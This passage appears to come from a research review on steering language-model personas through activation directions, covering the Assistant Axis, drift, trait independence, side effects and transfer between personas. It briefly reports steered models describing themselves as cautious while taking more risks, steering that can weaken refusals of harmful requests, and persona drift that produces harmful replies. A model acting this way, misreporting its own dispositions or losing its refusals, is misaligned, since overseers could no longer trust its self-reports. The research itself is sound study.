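The researchers tested whether post-training had created the role components by giving the instruction-tuned Gemma's replies to its base model and analysing the base model's activations. The base model's components were nearly identical to those of the instruction-tuned model. This suggests that the components come from pretraining, although some similarity was to be expected because both models processed the same text.

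The Assistant Axis is a model's average activations as the default assistant minus its average activations when fully playing a role. Steering models slightly away from the assistant end made them more likely to fully adopt a role, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style. Models also move along the axis without steering during long conversations. Coding and how-to questions kept them near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature moved them away. This drift predicted harmful or bizarre replies. Keeping activations within their normal range along the axis reduced such replies without making the models less capable.

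Drift can create a correlation between unrelated traits, just as pooling several personas can. Suppose that at any fixed point on the axis, deference and candour each have a standard deviation of 10 and are uncorrelated. Over a set of long conversations, the model's position varies with a standard deviation of one unit, and each unit away from the assistant adds 5 points of deference and removes 5 of candour. The covariance is then −25 and each variance is 125, so the correlation is −0.20. If researchers recorded the model's position on the axis for each reply, they could remove this effect.

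### Whether trait directions are independent

*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* compared the directions for three lists of traits in three model families. It measured each list's effective rank, roughly the number of independent dimensions its directions span, as a percentage of the number of directions. The Big Five and the Myers–Briggs types, both designed by personality theorists, scored 97–99%, so their directions were nearly orthogonal. An ad hoc list scored 85%. The independence therefore came mainly from how people designed the lists. Risk tolerance, deference and candour are also an ad hoc list, so their directions may well overlap.

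Other researchers describe the Big Five directions as related. *Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim, 2026) found them slightly coupled in two model families, and *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2025) concluded that they share a low-dimensional space. Feng and colleagues call their directions approximately orthogonal, but report that those for "nervous" and "careless" point partly in the same direction, perhaps because texts often describe anxious people as inattentive.

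These results conflict less than their wording suggests, because effective rank stays high even when directions overlap somewhat. On its usual definition, five directions with a cosine of 0.2 between every pair would still score about 98%. Yet a cosine of 0.2 is more than ten times what chance would produce in a network of this size. Researchers could fairly call such directions either nearly orthogonal or coupled.

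The overlap also matters less for behaviour than one might expect. In the comparison of three lists, subtracting from each direction the part that lies along the others eliminated the geometric overlap but hardly changed behaviour. Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim likewise found that making the directions orthogonal did not eliminate side effects on other traits and could weaken the steering.

### Angles as predictors of side effects

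Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, tested the link between the angles between directions and the side effects of steering. They tried to extract a direction for each of 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and disclosing uncertainty, in two Gemma models and one Qwen model. In each model, between 47 and 52 directions changed the behaviour they were meant to change. They applied these directions at five strengths while the model answered 96 prompts, and a judge scored every reply on all 67 behaviours from 1 to 4.

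Between a third and a half of the possible side effects of steering were statistically significant, with a median size of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points. The cosine between two directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, and the best of several refinements explained 23%. Checking whether a direction is orthogonal to the refusal direction, a common safety precaution, didn't predict whether steering would weaken refusals of harmful requests.

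One reason is that the cosine between two trait directions is symmetric, but the side effects of steering often aren't. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among trait pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Hunter and colleagues found similar asymmetry in fine-tuning, so it isn't limited to steering.

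*Playing Devil's Advocate (2026)* found that steering with directions for roles such as sceptic and devil's advocate changed sycophancy about as well as steering with a direction built specifically for sycophancy, even though the role directions had absolute cosine similarities below 0.17 with that direction. Roles that seem alike didn't always have similar directions. In Gemma, the judge direction was closer to the peacekeeper direction than to the sceptic direction.

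Ong and colleagues' data also show that the side effects of steering can differ greatly from the way traits vary in ordinary replies. A single pattern, a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variance in side effects. In unsteered replies scored on the same 67 behaviours, the largest pattern accounted for only 9% to 10%. Noise probably explains some of the gap, because the unsteered scores come from single replies, while each side effect is an average over many. Even so, a tester who measured only side effects would greatly overestimate how closely these behaviours are connected in normal use.

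A model of how a change at one layer affects later layers, fitted to unsteered text, still predicted the side effects fairly well. In 68% to 78% of cases, it correctly predicted whether a large side effect would be an increase or a decrease. Fitting a separate model of this kind to each persona's text would be an easy first check for side effects that depend on the persona.

### Traits as changes to the weights

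*Persona Cartography* (July 2026) looks for traits in the weights instead of the activations. The researchers trained low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to a model whose original weights stay fixed. For each Big Five trait, they trained one adapter to strengthen it and one to weaken it, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Multiplying an adapter by a larger number strengthened its effect on the trait, and adding several adapters together produced a mixed personality with roughly the sum of their effects.

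If the effects of adapters add, spillover is the same across the personas they produce. For example, an extraversion adapter that lowers conscientiousness by 0.3 on the default assistant would also lower it by 0.3 after another adapter has made the assistant neurotic. The reported additivity therefore suggests that spillover is stable, at least among trained personas and at moderate strengths. However, additivity was clearest for the traits that the adapters targeted. When the researchers combined adapters for extraversion and low conscientiousness in Llama 3.1 8B, those two scores were close to what each adapter produced alone, but the effects on the other three traits were harder to predict.

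The same project also analysed how traits vary without any adapter. Llama 3.1 8B, in its default persona, held 2,500 conversations with simulated users of different types and answered a 72-item questionnaire at the end of each. The answers produced four factors: tone, initiative, didacticism and epistemic caution. This is one of the few measurements of how a language model's traits relate within a single persona, though it relies on self-reports. Repeating it with a system prompt that assigns another persona would directly test whether the factors and their correlations change.

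### Steering stated and actual risk-taking

In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) asked whether one direction controls both what a model says about risk and how much risk it takes. Four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters chose how many cards to turn over in the card game described earlier and how many times to pump a balloon that might burst. In separate prompts, they answered a Big Five questionnaire and one about risky activities. The researchers built directions from several sources and counted an effect only if it was well outside the range random directions produced.

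Directions built from descriptions of a risk-taking person changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests and the choices in none of 40. Directions built from the model's own bold and cautious choices changed the choices in all 16 tests and mostly did not change the questionnaire answers. Directions built from instructions to take risks in the task affected both, but this was largely because the instructions mentioned large quantities, such as flipping as many cards as possible. After the researchers removed this and other superficial cues, 32% of the effect on choices remained.

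The researchers then added a direction for choices to one for self-reports, and stated and actual risk-taking rose or fell together in 91% of cases. When they reversed the self-report direction, the two moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases, so the model could describe itself as cautious while taking more risks. Stated and actual risk-taking are not closely linked in these networks. A correlation between them in one persona is therefore weak evidence of a shared disposition, and there is little reason to expect it in another persona.

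Actual risk-taking wasn't a single disposition either, since a direction built from choices in one game kept only 7% of its effect in the other. A tester who finds that risk tolerance and deference are related in the card game should therefore check whether they are also related in the balloon game before comparing personas.

### Directions carried from one persona to another

Several experiments have tested trait directions on personas or models other than the ones that produced them. *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* compares the directions themselves most directly. To extract a direction for being cunning, for example, the researchers told Qwen 2.5 7B that it was a fictional character known for being cunning. They used five characters for each end of the trait. Directions for the same trait built from different characters had a median cosine similarity of 0.595,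 compared with 0.003 for directions for different traits.

So the characters share much of each direction, but it is unclear how much of the rest is specific to the character and how much is noise. If noise made up 40% of each direction's squared length, two estimates of the same direction would have a cosine of 0.60. Extracting the direction again from the same character would show how much noise there is. The agreement between characters could also overstate how much of the trait itself they share, since cunning characters may resemble each other in other ways.

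*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining (2026)* also found that directions for four traits, taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B, still steered the model after post-training. *Personality Vector (2025)* added weight changes trained for particular traits to models that play specific characters, and could still shift the extraversion of a model playing Beethoven. Together with Gilg and colleagues' finding that one formula predicts the choices of both the assistant and an evil persona, these results make it likely that personas share much of the machinery for single traits.

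*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs (2025)* found that Big Five directions detected traits well but had little influence when the prompt already contained explicit personality cues. Persona prompts usually contain such cues, so a direction that works on the default assistant may have much less effect under a detailed character description.

Kocielnik and colleagues applied each direction with no role and with the model acting as a make-up artist, a political columnist and a web developer. But they pooled the results, and their statistical model allowed a role to change the average effect of all directions, not to change one direction's effects more than another's. They could use their existing data to test whether each direction's side effects change with the persona. The three roles have little to do with risk, though, so similar results across them would be weak evidence that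 the same holds for a gambler or a courtier.

None of these experiments extracts directions for many traits in several personas and compares both the angles and the side effects. Ong and colleagues' procedure would work for this, but it took about 128,000 replies per model, and each additional persona would need as many again. Limiting it to a dozen traits would require far fewer replies.

### Why the same geometry can produce different behaviour

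Even if that experiment found identical angles and side effects in every persona, the correlations between traits could still change. Suppose deference depends on activity along a direction *a*, and candour on activity along a direction *c*. Across situations, their covariance in persona *p* is

Cov(deference, candour) = *a*ᵀ *Σ*_p *c*

where *Σ*_p is the covariance matrix of the activations across situations in that persona. The directions *a* and *c* may belong to the network, but *Σ*_p depends on how the character responds to each situation.

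The correlation between deference and candour can reverse between the default assistant and the loyal lieutenant from the first example, even if the traits' directions, *a* and *c*, are orthogonal in both personas. The cosine is then zero in both, and steering along *a* changes deference with no spillover into candour. In the default persona, situations that raise activity along *a* tend to lower it along *c*, so the traits correlate at −0.48. The lieutenant's commander raises activity along both, so the traits correlate at +0.48.

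Side effects can also differ between personas when the underlying mechanism is the same, so a difference in side effects is not enough to show that the mechanism differs. Suppose steering adds 1 to the log odds that a model gives way to the user, whichever persona it has. A persona that gives way 50% of the time would then do so 73% of the time, but one that gives way 95% of the time would rise only to 98%.

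Such ceilings are common. Feng and colleagues' model scored 93.5 out of 100 for dependability before steering and 92.7 under the strongest steering towards dependability, while steering towards carelessness raised its carelessness score from 2.8 to 96.2. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist (2026)* found the same pattern in an audit of 53 traits, where steering mostly brought out departures from the trained defaults. In one Qwen model, steering raised exaggeration by 42 points on average and didn't raise respectfulness at all. A persona that starts out careless would leave much more room for dependability, and any side effects, to increase. Testers should therefore report each persona's starting level and compare side effects in log odds as well as in points.
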